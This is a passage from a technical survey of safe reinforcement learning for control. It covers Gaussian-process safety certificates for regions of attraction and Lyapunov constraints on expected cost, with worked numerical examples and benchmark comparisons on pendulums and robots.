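For example, an agent might measure a single error of 0.3 and use a noise variance of 0.01 and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two pairs. At the measured pair, the prediction is 0.297 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At distance 1 it is 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and at distance 3 the measurement has almost no effect. The formula for σ does not include the measured values y, so the agent can calculate before taking a measurement how much it would reduce its uncertainty.

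The confidence interval is μ(z) ± βσ(z), and the safety argument depends on the multiplier β. The interval must contain the true error at every state and action, and after every number of measurements, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2017 paper uses

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s now bounds the size of the noise. B is an upper bound on the norm of g, a measure of how large and how irregular the function is. The information capacity γ is the most that n measurements could reveal about g, and for common kernels it grows more slowly than n.

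### From grid points to a region

The agent needs an upper bound on the Lyapunov function V at the next state. Let m(x, u) be the predicted next state and L_V a Lipschitz constant of V. (L denotes Lipschitz constants from here on, not the Lyapunov function.) If the true next state is within βσ of the prediction, then V at the next state is at most

U(x, u) = V(m(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u).

The 2016 method does not need this step because it works in continuous time, where the rate of change of V is ∇V multiplied by the dynamics. This rate is linear in the unknown error, so the Gaussian process predicts it directly. However, the agent must measure or approximate the time derivative of the state.

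No computer can compare U with V at infinitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point, they require V to fall by more than a safety margin:

U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L_Δ τ, where L_Δ = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. To see why this margin is enough, compare any state with its nearest grid point, at most τ away. The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π τ, so the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next states differs by at most L_V times that. V at the two current states differs by at most L_V τ. The two differences add up to L_Δ τ, so if V falls by more than this at the grid point, it also falls at the other state. (A state near the edge of a sublevel set can have its nearest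 grid point just outside, so the check should include those points too.)

### Exploring without leaving

The 2017 algorithm repeats five steps.

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the predicted cost and the upper bound U.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes the check.
3. List the state-action pairs that start in this sublevel set and have U(x, u) ≤ c, so that the next state stays inside.
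4. Drive the system to the pair on the list with the widest confidence interval, and measure the next state.
5. Refit the Gaussian process with the new measurement.

The 2016 method kept the policy fixed, so it had no first step, and the agent chose only which state to measure. The 2017 algorithm uses the current policy as a backup. Whenever exploration reaches the edge of the region, this policy takes over and brings the state back towards the origin.

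This gives the agent more freedom than Perkins and Barto's design, in which every action must lower V. An exploratory action can raise V as long as the state stays in the certified region. In the scalar example, with the coefficient known to within 0.05 and the state at 1.5, only actions below −0.375 are certain to lower x². But the agent may try any action below 0.125, because the next state will stay under 2.0, from which the policy can recover.

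The example also shows the benefit of measuring where the uncertainty is greatest. An error of e in the coefficient shifts the predicted next state by e|x|, so predictions are least certain at the edge of the region, and a measurement there gives the most information about the coefficient. Suppose the coefficient's range covers two standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Narrowing the range from ±0.05 to ±0.01 then takes four measurements just inside x = 2.0, but 62 at x = 0.5.

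### Three theorems and their assumptions

All three theorems in the 2017 paper apply to deterministic, discrete-time systems, although the measurements may be noisy. The designer must supply a Lyapunov function V, an initial policy that stabilises a small set of states around the origin, and Lipschitz constants for V, the dynamics and the policies. The statistical model must also have a multiplier β that makes its confidence intervals valid everywhere at once.

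Theorem 2 covers a single policy. If every grid point in a sublevel set passes the check, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V decreases at every state in the set, and the set lies inside the region of attraction. Theorem 3 extends this to the whole learning process. If the algorithm chooses each new policy subject to the check, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all the sublevel sets it certifies lie inside their policies' true regions of attraction. The bound on the failure probability does not grow with the number of updates, because the confidence intervals hold jointly for every number of measurements.

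Theorem 4 concerns exploration and needs stronger assumptions. The model must be a Gaussian process, the designer must know a bound B on the norm of g, the agent must observe the full state, and the noise must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The agent must also be able to reach any state in the certified region. Under these conditions, no measurement takes the system out of the region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also certified at least as many state-action pairs as an ideal explorer that starts from the same safe set and learns V at the next state to within an error ε. The agent never certifies more pairs than that explorer could with ε = 0.

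The number of measurements in this theorem grows at least in proportion to the number of grid pairs that could ever be certified, and to 1/ε². The theorem shows that safe exploration does not get stuck early, but it gives little idea of how long it takes in practice. It also compares the agent only with explorers that use the same V. A poorly shaped V can limit the certified region no matter how much data the agent collects, which is one reason later researchers trained networks to shape V.

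### The gap around the origin

The grid check always fails close to the equilibrium, even if the model is perfect. Since V is never negative, neither is U, so a grid point can pass only if V(x) exceeds the margin L_Δ τ. The grid point nearest the origin is at most τ away from it, so V there is at most L_V τ, which is less than the margin. If that point is the origin itself, the theorem exempts it, but then no check covers the states around it.

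In the scalar example, suppose the coefficient is known exactly and the grid points are 0.002 apart, so τ is 0.001. For states up to 2.5, the slope of x² is at most 5, L_f is 1.2 and L_π is 0.7, so L_Δ is 5 × 1.2 × 1.7 + 5 = 15.2 and the margin is 0.0152. Near the origin, the policy halves the state, which lowers x² by 0.75x². This exceeds the margin only when the state is more than 0.142 from the origin. At the outer end, the check succeeds up to about 2.48.

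The check therefore proves that the state comes within about 0.142 of the origin. One step from there cannot take it farther than 1.2 × 1.7 × 0.142, or about 0.29, after which V falls again. So the state stays near the equilibrium, but the check does not prove that it converges. A finer grid shrinks the gap but does not close it, and halving the gap takes four times as many points.

Both papers handle the gap with an assumption. The 2016 paper assumes that V already decreases throughout a small initial set, and notes that this is true if the known model is stable near the origin and the slope of the model error is zero there. In the paper's pendulum experiment, the model has the wrong mass and no friction, so the slope of the error is not zero. The 2017 paper assumes that the initial policy stabilises a small set, but the practical algorithm then retrains the whole policy network, so the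 new policy may act differently in that set. To prove convergence, the designer needs a separate argument for the new policy near the origin.

### The price of a grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 200 points per axis, a pendulum's two-dimensional state space needs 40,000 points, while the six-dimensional state space of Perkins and Barto's three-joint arm would need 64 trillion. Checking those at a million points per second would take two years, and the algorithm repeats the check after every policy update. Distance in the 2017 paper is the sum of the differences along all axes, so at the same grid spacing, τ is three times as large in six dimensions as in two, and the margin grows with τ.

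Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the check does not have to run in real time, since any certified policy can control the system safely while the next one is being computed. For larger systems they suggest refining the grid only where necessary, and later verifiers avoid uniform grids.

### Two simulated pendulums

The 2016 experiment used a pendulum balanced upright, with a motor too weak to recover it from angles beyond 30 degrees. The pendulum had a mass of 0.15 kg, but the designer's linear model assumed 0.10 kg and ignored friction. A standard linear design based on this model produced the policy and a quadratic V. The initial safe set covered angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

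The wrong model alone gave a region of attraction that was too large and included states from which the real pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one and was noticeably smaller, mainly because of the grid margin.

In the 2017 experiment, the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The initial policy was optimal for a model with too little mass and no friction, so it pushed too weakly and stabilised only a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true region. The controller performed far better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

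The experiment used the policy's value function as V. Because the experiment discounts future costs, V was only a candidate Lyapunov function, and any proof that it was a valid one had to come from the grid check.

The algorithm used in the experiments differs from the one in the theorems. Finding the policy with the largest certifiable region is intractable, so the practical version trains the network by gradient descent on the predicted cost plus a penalty based on U, then computes the region for the resulting policy. If the region shrinks, the agent can go back to the previous policy. The practical version loses the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4, as the paper acknowledges, but computing the region separately would preserve the safety guarantee if the confidence intervals were valid.

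In both experiments, however, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) fixed the multiplier β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. For a Gaussian prediction, an interval of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time at any one state. Theorems 2 and 3 require the intervals to be correct at all states at once, so they do not cover a run with this multiplier. If a region had 20 parts far enough apart for their errors to be independent, all 20 intervals would be correct only 39 per cent of the time. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote that their choice gives a condition for each state separately, yet they described the practical algorithm as keeping its safety guarantees.

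The theoretical multiplier would have been too large to use in 2016. The formula in that paper sets its square to 2B + 300γ ln³(n/δ). With n = 100 measurements and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is above 480 even if γ is only 1. In the scalar example, a range of 0.05 obtained with a multiplier of 2 would widen to 12, and the designer could not certify anything.

### A bound that engineers cannot supply

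Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, list both papers among the control methods that lose their guarantees because they fix the multiplier. Fiedler et al. replaced the information capacity, a worst case over all possible measurements, with a quantity computed from the measurements taken. In their tests with 50 measurements, this gave multipliers between 4.2 and 5.0 for failure probabilities from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. For each of 50 functions, the intervals contained the whole function in all 10,000 repetitions.

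A multiplier of 4.5 still leaves a useful certified region. In the scalar example, it would widen the range from 0.05 to 0.11 and shrink the region from 2.0 to 1.6. But the intervals also depend on choosing the right kernel. When the true functions varied on a shorter length scale than the kernel assumed, 6 of the 50 fell outside the intervals, which had a nominal failure limit of 1 per cent. A version of the bound that allows for a wrong kernel gave wider intervals, which again contained all the functions.

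The new formula still needs the norm bound B. A kernel defines a class of functions made up of weighted sums Σαᵢk(zᵢ, z) and their limits. The squared norm of such a finite sum is ΣΣαᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). A bound on the norm also bounds the function's values and, for smooth kernels, its slope. The reverse does not hold, so an engineer who knows how large a friction force can get and how quickly it can change still does not know B. In the 2016 paper, B also determines the Lipschitz constant of the model error, so setting B too low makes both the confidence intervals and the grid margin too small.

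In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. To test what goes wrong without such a number, they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with a norm of 10. SafeOpt uses the same kind of confidence interval to tune a setting by trial while avoiding values that perform below a threshold.

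| Multiplier | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Computed with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

The function was artificial, and SafeOpt does not certify regions of attraction, so these rates do not carry over to the pendulum. The risk also varies widely between functions. In a related test with 100 functions, a multiplier of 2 failed in 2,727 of 10,000 data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The measurements in that test covered only a quarter of the interval on which the group checked the predictions, and an agent that expands a safe region extrapolates similarly. Setting B very high does not solve the problem, because the confidence intervals can become so wide that the agent never leaves its initial safe set.

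### Replies to the criticism

One response is to treat the model error as a random draw from the Gaussian process, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did in their 2016 experiment. The predicted probabilities are then correct by assumption, and no norm is needed. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) object in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a controller is usually applied to one fixed, unknown system, not a random one. A guarantee that holds on average over many possible systems may fail for the actual system.

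In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues proposed basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the measurement noise. The Gaussian process is then used only to choose where to measure next, so a poor multiplier can slow learning but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that control engineers can often derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation but have no established way to obtain the norm.

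The proposal concerns tuning, but the same reasoning can expand a region of attraction. In the scalar example, suppose the designer knows only that the next state changes by at most 1.25 per unit of x when the motor pushes with its full 0.5. A noise-free measurement at x = 2.0 gives a next state of 1.9. At any larger x, the next state is therefore at most 1.9 + 1.25(x − 2.0), which is less than x as long as x is below 2.4. A measurement at 2.4 extends the region to 2.48, and further measurements bring it closer to 2.5. This is slower than if the designer knew the system was linear, because the first measurement could then give the coefficient. In several dimensions, the agent would need measurements near every part of the region's boundary.

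Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. Data alone give only a lower bound, because the smoothest function through a finite set of points never has a larger norm than the true function. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the measurements and take a high value among their norms. They prove that this value exceeds the true norm with a chosen probability, and they used the method to tune a controller for a real inverted pendulum. Their proof assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption is hard to check for a single physical system, and it reintroduces some of the randomness that the norm bound was meant to avoid.

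Wenzel and colleagues avoid this assumption by tracking how the lower bound rises as measurements become denser, then extrapolating to its limit. If the function is somewhat smoother than its kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate. The method excludes the popular Gaussian kernel and requires noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere in the domain. This suits an engineer approximating a controller that already exists on a computer, but an agent exploring an unknown machine cannot collect such data without first knowing where it is safe.

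### Newer bounds and larger systems

Work from 2026 has made the intervals tighter. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for functions with several outputs that holds with certainty if the noise is bounded. It has the same structure as a Gaussian-process interval, so existing methods can adopt it easily. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds, including its own new one, on a safe-control task. The new bound did best with many measurements, but with few, the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues led to a success rate up to about 1 per cent higher.

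Even with tighter intervals, the designer still needs a value for the norm bound B. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem, and suggests multiplying the norm estimated from data by a safety factor. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes that the designer knows the bound.

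Researchers still combine a known model, a learned estimate of its error and a Lyapunov function. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) needs only a linear model that some controller can stabilise, and learns the nonlinear remainder while the system runs. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) alternates between refining the model and enlarging the region in which the agent can remain safe, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* still lists the difficulty of scaling and tuning Gaussian processes as a barrier for complex robots.

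Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and accept a policy only if it is safe under all of them, without using a grid over the states. With enough draws, at least one is likely to be close to the true system, so a policy that is safe under every draw by a small margin is likely to be safe on the true system too. For high-dimensional tasks, they replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They also tested the approach on a real robot.

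The proof still requires a known norm bound, and the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With B = 3 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, Vignola and colleagues' formula gives at least 37,000 draws for two state variables and more than 2 trillion for six. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers. They also define safety differently from stability, as a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. A policy can stay within that limit without ever bringing the state to an equilibrium.

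## Lyapunov constraints on expected cost in policy updates

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) used Lyapunov functions to keep the expected total of a second cost, such as the number of collisions per trip, under a limit, rather than to bring the system to an equilibrium. Every policy the agent uses during training has to meet this limit. The Lyapunov function's value at a state is an upper bound on how much of the second cost the agent should expect from there on.

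The agent computes this Lyapunov function from its current policy, so no designer has to supply one. Chow and colleagues considered hand-made Lyapunov functions a major drawback of the earlier work by Perkins and Barto and by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

### A limit on a second cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the agent minimises one expected cost while keeping a second expected cost under a limit. Besides the ordinary cost r(x, u), each state has a constraint cost d(x), which is never negative. Let D_π(x) be the expected total constraint cost of policy π from state x, discounted by g at each step. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total of r from the starting state x₀, subject to

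D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀.

For a delivery robot, each move might cost 1, and each step on an obstacle might have a constraint cost of 1. Without discounting, a limit of 5 allows an average of up to five obstacle steps per trip. The limit can also apply to a probability. The designer adds a flag to the state that records whether the robot has entered a dangerous area, and assigns a constraint cost of 1 to the first visit only, so the expected total constraint cost equals the probability of a visit.

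Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy one state at a time. This makes a limit on the whole trip hard to enforce, because whether a risk is acceptable at one state depends on the risks the policy takes elsewhere. One simple remedy is to divide the limit equally among the steps. With a limit of 5 and trips of up to 200 steps, the agent's chance of hitting an obstacle must then be at most 0.025 at every step, even if the rest of its route is clear.

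### One inequality for each state

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy B that already meets the limit. They look for a function L that is never negative and satisfies

d(x) + g E_B[L(x')] ≤ L(x) at every state x, and L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Here E_B[L(x')] is the expected value of L at the next state under the baseline. In this section, L denotes this function, not a Lipschitz constant. The 2018 paper does not discount, so g is 1, and it assumes every trip ends within a fixed number of steps, after which L is zero. The baseline's expected constraint cost D_B is one such function. It satisfies the first condition with equality because it is a value function with d as the cost.

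Any other policy π that satisfies the same inequality also meets the limit. To prove this, apply the inequality at x₀, then apply it again to L at the next state, and so on. After n steps this gives

L(x₀) ≥ E_π[d(x₀) + g d(x₁) + … + gⁿ⁻¹ d(xₙ₋₁)] + gⁿ E_π[L(xₙ)].

The last term is never negative, so dropping it preserves the inequality. As n grows, the remaining sum approaches D_π(x₀), so D_π(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀. The agent can therefore ensure that a policy's expected total cost stays within d₀ by checking the policy at each state.

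### Why this is not stability

An agent that circles forever through states with no constraint cost has D_π = 0, so it meets any limit. L can be zero all along the circle, which the usual conditions on a Lyapunov function rule out. Perkins and Barto's function guaranteed that the agent would reach a goal, but the cost constraint does not require it to reach any particular state. In Point-Circle, one of the group's later test tasks, the agent earns its reward by running around a circle, so a policy that brought it to rest would fail.

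Using the squared distance from an equilibrium as the constraint cost does not guarantee stability, because discounting can keep the total below the limit even when the state diverges. Value functions have the same problem. With g = 0.9, the diverging system x' = 1.05x from the first section has a total discounted cost of about 129 from x = 1, so it meets a limit of 130.

The guarantee is also weaker than many people would expect from the word "safe". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* points out that a limit on expected cost does not by itself keep trajectories inside a safe set. A robot that has no collisions on 99 trips and 500 on the hundredth still averages 5 per trip. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 with a constraint cost of 100 adds only 0.66 to the total.

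### Sharing out the unused budget

Suppose the limit is 5 and the baseline's expected constraint cost is 3. If L is simply D_B, a new policy may not take any step that raises the expected constraint cost, and the remaining 2 goes unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x), which is never negative, to the constraint cost before they compute L. This gives

L(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + g E_B[L(x')].

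The baseline now satisfies the inequality with ε(x) to spare, and a new policy may use up this slack:

g E_π[L(x')] − g E_B[L(x')] ≤ ε(x).

If ε is the same at every state, it adds ε/(1 − g) to L(x₀). The largest value that keeps L(x₀) within the limit is

ε = (1 − g)(d₀ − D_B(x₀)).

With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy may raise the expected constraint cost at each state by up to 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, calculated as if the baseline resumed after that step. The discounted sum of these increases is at most 2, so the total stays within 5.

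An equal allowance can slow policy improvement. Suppose that every trip begins at a junction, where the baseline takes a detour and a shortcut would raise the expected constraint cost by 0.5. If the allowance is 0.02, the new policy can take the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.04, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. The next update starts from this policy and can raise the probability a little further. The agent needs 29 updates before it can take the shortcut every time, even though the unused budget at the start was four times the shortcut's added cost.

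The 2018 paper also derives the auxiliary cost with the largest sum over all states, which assigns the whole budget to the state that the baseline visits least. Almost any action is allowed at that state, but L is so high there that the new policy can hardly visit it more often. The neural network versions use the equal allowance instead.

### Safe policy iteration

When the dynamics are known and the number of states is finite, the method repeats four steps.

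1. Compute the current policy's expected constraint cost, the auxiliary cost and L.
2. Compute V(x), the current policy's expected total of the ordinary cost from each state.
3. At each state, find the action probabilities with the lowest expected value of r(x, u) + V(x'), among those that satisfy the inequality for L.
4. Make the result the new baseline.

Each new policy meets the limit because it satisfies the inequality for L. It is also no worse than the previous one from any state. The current policy is always one of the options in step 3, so the best option has an expected r(x, u) + V(x') of at most V(x). Applying this inequality repeatedly along the trajectory, as in the proof above, shows that the new policy's total cost is at most V(x).

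The method can improve the policy steadily and still miss the best one. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on each trip, and the shortcut at each leads over one obstacle. The first shortcut saves 1 unit of ordinary cost and the second saves 10. With a limit of one expected obstacle per trip and no discounting, the best policy always takes the second shortcut and never the first, saving 10 units. An equal allowance at each junction instead raises both probabilities together until they approach one half, where the limit is reached and the savings level off at 5.5. To save more, the robot would have to take the first shortcut less often so that it could take the second more often. But the method updates each state separately, and taking the first shortcut less often would raise the ordinary cost at the first junction, so the update there does not make that change.

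Chow and colleagues prove that their approach can reach the optimum if the baseline policy is already close enough to the optimal one and the auxiliary cost is based on the distance between them. The condition is very strict. If d is at most 1 and a trip lasts at most T steps, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions may differ by no more than (d₀ − D_B(x₀))/(2T²). For a limit of 5, trips of 200 steps and a baseline with no constraint cost, that is about 0.006 percentage points. Checking the condition also requires knowing how far the baseline is from the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality, though the algorithms often came close in experiments.

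### The grid world

The 2018 experiments used a 25 by 25 grid. The agent started in a corner and had to reach a goal on the opposite side. Each move reduced the reward by 1, reaching the goal added 1,000, and each step on an obstacle had a constraint cost of 1. In 5 per cent of moves, the agent went in a random direction. The results are averages over 20 trials.

With known dynamics, safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50 per cent. The equal-share rule also met the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. Exact linear programming finds the best policy but scales badly. On a 60 by 60 grid it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds, in about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each.

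For unknown dynamics, the group replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. One critic network estimates the ordinary cost that follows each action, a second estimates the constraint cost, and a third estimates the time left until the episode ends. The second and third estimates together give the Lyapunov function L. The algorithm computes the permitted action probabilities at a batch of recorded states and trains a policy network to match them. The group built one version based on Q-learning (SDQN) and another based on policy iteration (SDPI).

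The proof no longer covers these agents, because the critics can be wrong and the policy network can deviate from the probabilities it is supposed to imitate, especially at states outside the batch. The group also began training with a random policy, which may not meet the limit that the theorem requires the baseline to meet. They report that once an agent found a safe policy, all its later policies stayed safe.

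That leaves open how long the agent is unsafe beforehand. In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) ran SDQN on similar grids and found that it became safe only at the end of training.

### Projecting parameters or actions

A robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, so an agent cannot list every action and its probability. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposed two ways to apply the inequality to a policy network that outputs such commands.

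Parameter projection restricts each change Δθ to the network's parameters. It replaces the inequality at each state with a straight-line approximation around the current parameters. That still leaves infinitely many constraints, one per state, so the method averages them over sampled states. With an equal allowance, the average reduces to

D_B(x₀) + s·Δθ ≤ d₀,

where s is the slope of the expected constraint cost with respect to the parameters. L no longer appears in this formula. It is the constraint of constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues had published in 2017, and the 2019 paper points out the equivalence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes what CPO adds: a cap on how far an update may change the policy, and a search that shortens a step if it fails a check on estimated costs.

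An update can satisfy the average constraint and still cause a large violation. In the earlier case with an allowance of 0.02, suppose the baseline spends 1 per cent of its discounted time in a narrow corridor, and the new policy raises the expected constraint cost by 1.5 at each step there. Averaged over the baseline's state visits, the rise is 0.015, so the update passes. If the update also sends the agent into the corridor ten times as often, the average rise under the new policy is 0.15 per step, and the total constraint cost goes from 3 to 18. A separate constraint at each state would block this update, because 1.5 is far above 0.02. A penalty on large policy changes makes such shifts less likely but does not rule them out.

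Action projection leaves the parameters alone and corrects each action before the agent carries it out. Let a be the action that the network proposes, b the baseline's action at the same state, and w the slope of the constraint critic with respect to the action at b. A final layer moves a to the nearest action that satisfies

w·(a − b) ≤ ε.

If a already satisfies this, it stays as it is. Otherwise the layer outputs a − λw, where

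λ = [w·(a − b) − ε]/(w·w).

The 2019 paper prints this result as a + λw, but the sign should be minus. For example, if b = 0, w = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and the proposed action is 0.1, then w·a is 0.05, which exceeds ε, and λ is 0.12. Subtracting λw = 0.06 gives an action of 0.04 and lowers w·a to exactly 0.02. Adding it gives an action of 0.16 and raises w·a to 0.08.

This method applies the constraint at every state the agent visits, not just on average. But the straight-line approximation can fail. Suppose the baseline drives a robot down the middle of a corridor, where a slight turn to either side doesn't change the risk. The slope w is then zero, so the layer allows any action, including a sharp turn into the wall.

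Errors in the critics also affect both methods. As a safeguard, when a policy exceeds the limit, Chow and colleagues have the agent stop pursuing its task and change the parameters only to lower the constraint cost. This safeguard acts only after an update has produced an unsafe policy. They also suggest training with a limit slightly below the real one.

### Simulated robots and a real one

The group tested both projections on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 10 random seeds each. In one task, a two-legged robot is rewarded for running fast but incurs a constraint cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The cost limit is 50 per 200-step episode, so the robot may exceed the speed limit in a quarter of the steps. In Point-Circle, the agent is rewarded for following a circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the other two tasks, a point robot and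 a four-legged robot collect apples and avoid bombs.

The projections quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit, while agents without constraints exceeded it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. The main baseline was the Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint cost, weighted by λ, to the ordinary cost and raises λ while the constraint cost is over the limit. Its constraint cost tended to oscillate around the limit. In one version of Point-Circle it earned much more reward than the projections but violated the limit more often, and in another it matched them on both reward and violations.

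These results are weak evidence about CPO itself, because the comparison replaces CPO with the group's own parameter projection, which lacks CPO's search for a shorter step. The group also tuned every algorithm, including whether to use the safeguard, and reported the best setting. On a physical robot, the trial runs needed for such tuning could themselves be unsafe.

In the fifth task, a simulated robot had to navigate to a goal 5 to 10 metres away, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. The constraint cost measured how fast it was moving when it hit something. Over 50 runs, the robot reached the goal within the collision limit more often with the projections than with the other methods. Yet in this task, the closest to real use, every method, including the projections, ended training with an average constraint cost above the threshold of 100, the limit that the theory is meant to guarantee.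 Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict threshold.

The group then ran a policy trained with action projection on a real Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in an office. The robot drove 500 metres in total, completing 12 tasks five times each, and avoided furniture and people walking past. It wobbled more than it had in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped, and it sometimes stayed where it was when it could not find a clear path. The policy transferred well to a real building, but the drive did not test safety during training, which had taken place in simulation.

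### Constrained policy optimization and Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods are simpler to build and need no safe baseline. In theory, they meet the limit once λ has settled, but the policies before then may break it. A high starting value of λ makes the agent overly cautious, while a low one lets it violate the limit for longer. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) nevertheless describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among those that do not learn a model of the dynamics. It also describes a variant that reduces the swings around the limit by adjusting λ with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule from engineering.

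Benchmarks do not give a consistent ranking. *GUARD* (2023) compares methods built on trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy. The table shows three of its tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal among eight hazards. Each cell gives the reward, then the constraint cost.

| Method | Point robot | Walking robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 26.0; 6.8 | 63.2; 9.9 | 94.7; 35.7 |
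| Lagrangian | 26.3; 2.1 | 33.3; 2.5 | 15.5; 7.5 |
| CPO | 26.5; 2.6 | 60.1; 9.2 | 114.9; 15.2 |
| Safety layer | 16.7; 4.1 | 37.9; 20.4 | 18.1; 10.8 |

The Lagrangian method had a lower constraint cost than CPO in all three tasks, but it lost much of the reward on the two harder robots. CPO barely reduced the walking robot's constraint cost. The safety layer in the last row corrects actions to satisfy a constraint on the next step only, and Chow and colleagues extended this idea to whole trajectories to build action projection. The safety layer doubled the walking robot's constraint cost, so correcting actions with a learned model can do harm.

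CPO also violated its constraint in all four tasks in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), because of approximation errors. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods also stayed above the cost limit. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses industrial planning problems, CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO were among the most stable methods, while Lagrangian methods that reuse old data were less consistent.

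*GUARD* and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, do not include Chow and colleagues' algorithms in their comparisons. Both include CPO, whose results give some indication of how parameter projection would perform, because parameter projection uses the same constraint but lacks CPO's check on each step.

### Later additions

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) included parameter projection in its tests on Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds. The paper's method adds a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as an update approaches the edge of the permitted set. This method rarely broke the limit during training, but it earned less reward. No method learned a policy that performed well on the tasks with a four-legged robot.

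Jeddi and colleagues tried to remove the need for a safe baseline, which is often unavailable. They gave SDQN a Transformer, a network that can draw on a long history of observations, and trained several other networks to predict the probability that an action will lead to a violation. The agent picks the action with the lowest weighted sum of the predicted probability and its uncertainty. The agent learned a safe policy on a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles, though it could see only a small window around itself. On grids with fixed obstacles, it met the limit even in early episodes.

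This is an experimental result without a new proof. At the start of training, the networks have little data on violations from which to predict them. Jeddi and colleagues also give the uncertainty a weight of −2,000, which favours uncertain actions over well-understood ones because the agent minimises the sum. They justify a low weight by saying that SDQN already keeps exploration safe, but SDQN's guarantee depends on the safe baseline they set out to do without.

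*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes another approach to exploration. In 2020, Huh and colleagues used a separate policy to drive the agent along the boundary of its safe set, where new data are most useful. The review also lists two open problems for Lyapunov methods in general: whether the Lyapunov function remains valid when a network only approximates it, and whether it does when the agent reaches states unlike those in its training data.

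## Training neural networks as Lyapunov functions

The sublevel sets of a quadratic function are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, and the region of attraction usually has a different shape. Suppose a system consists of two independent copies of the clipped system from the first section. Each copy returns to zero from anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5, so the region of attraction is a square. The function x₁² + x₂² decreases throughout this square, but its largest sublevel set inside it is a disc that covers 79 per cent of the area, and no ellipse in the square is larger. With six copies, the largest ellipsoid inside the region of attraction covers only 8 per cent of it, and with twelve, 0.03 per cent.

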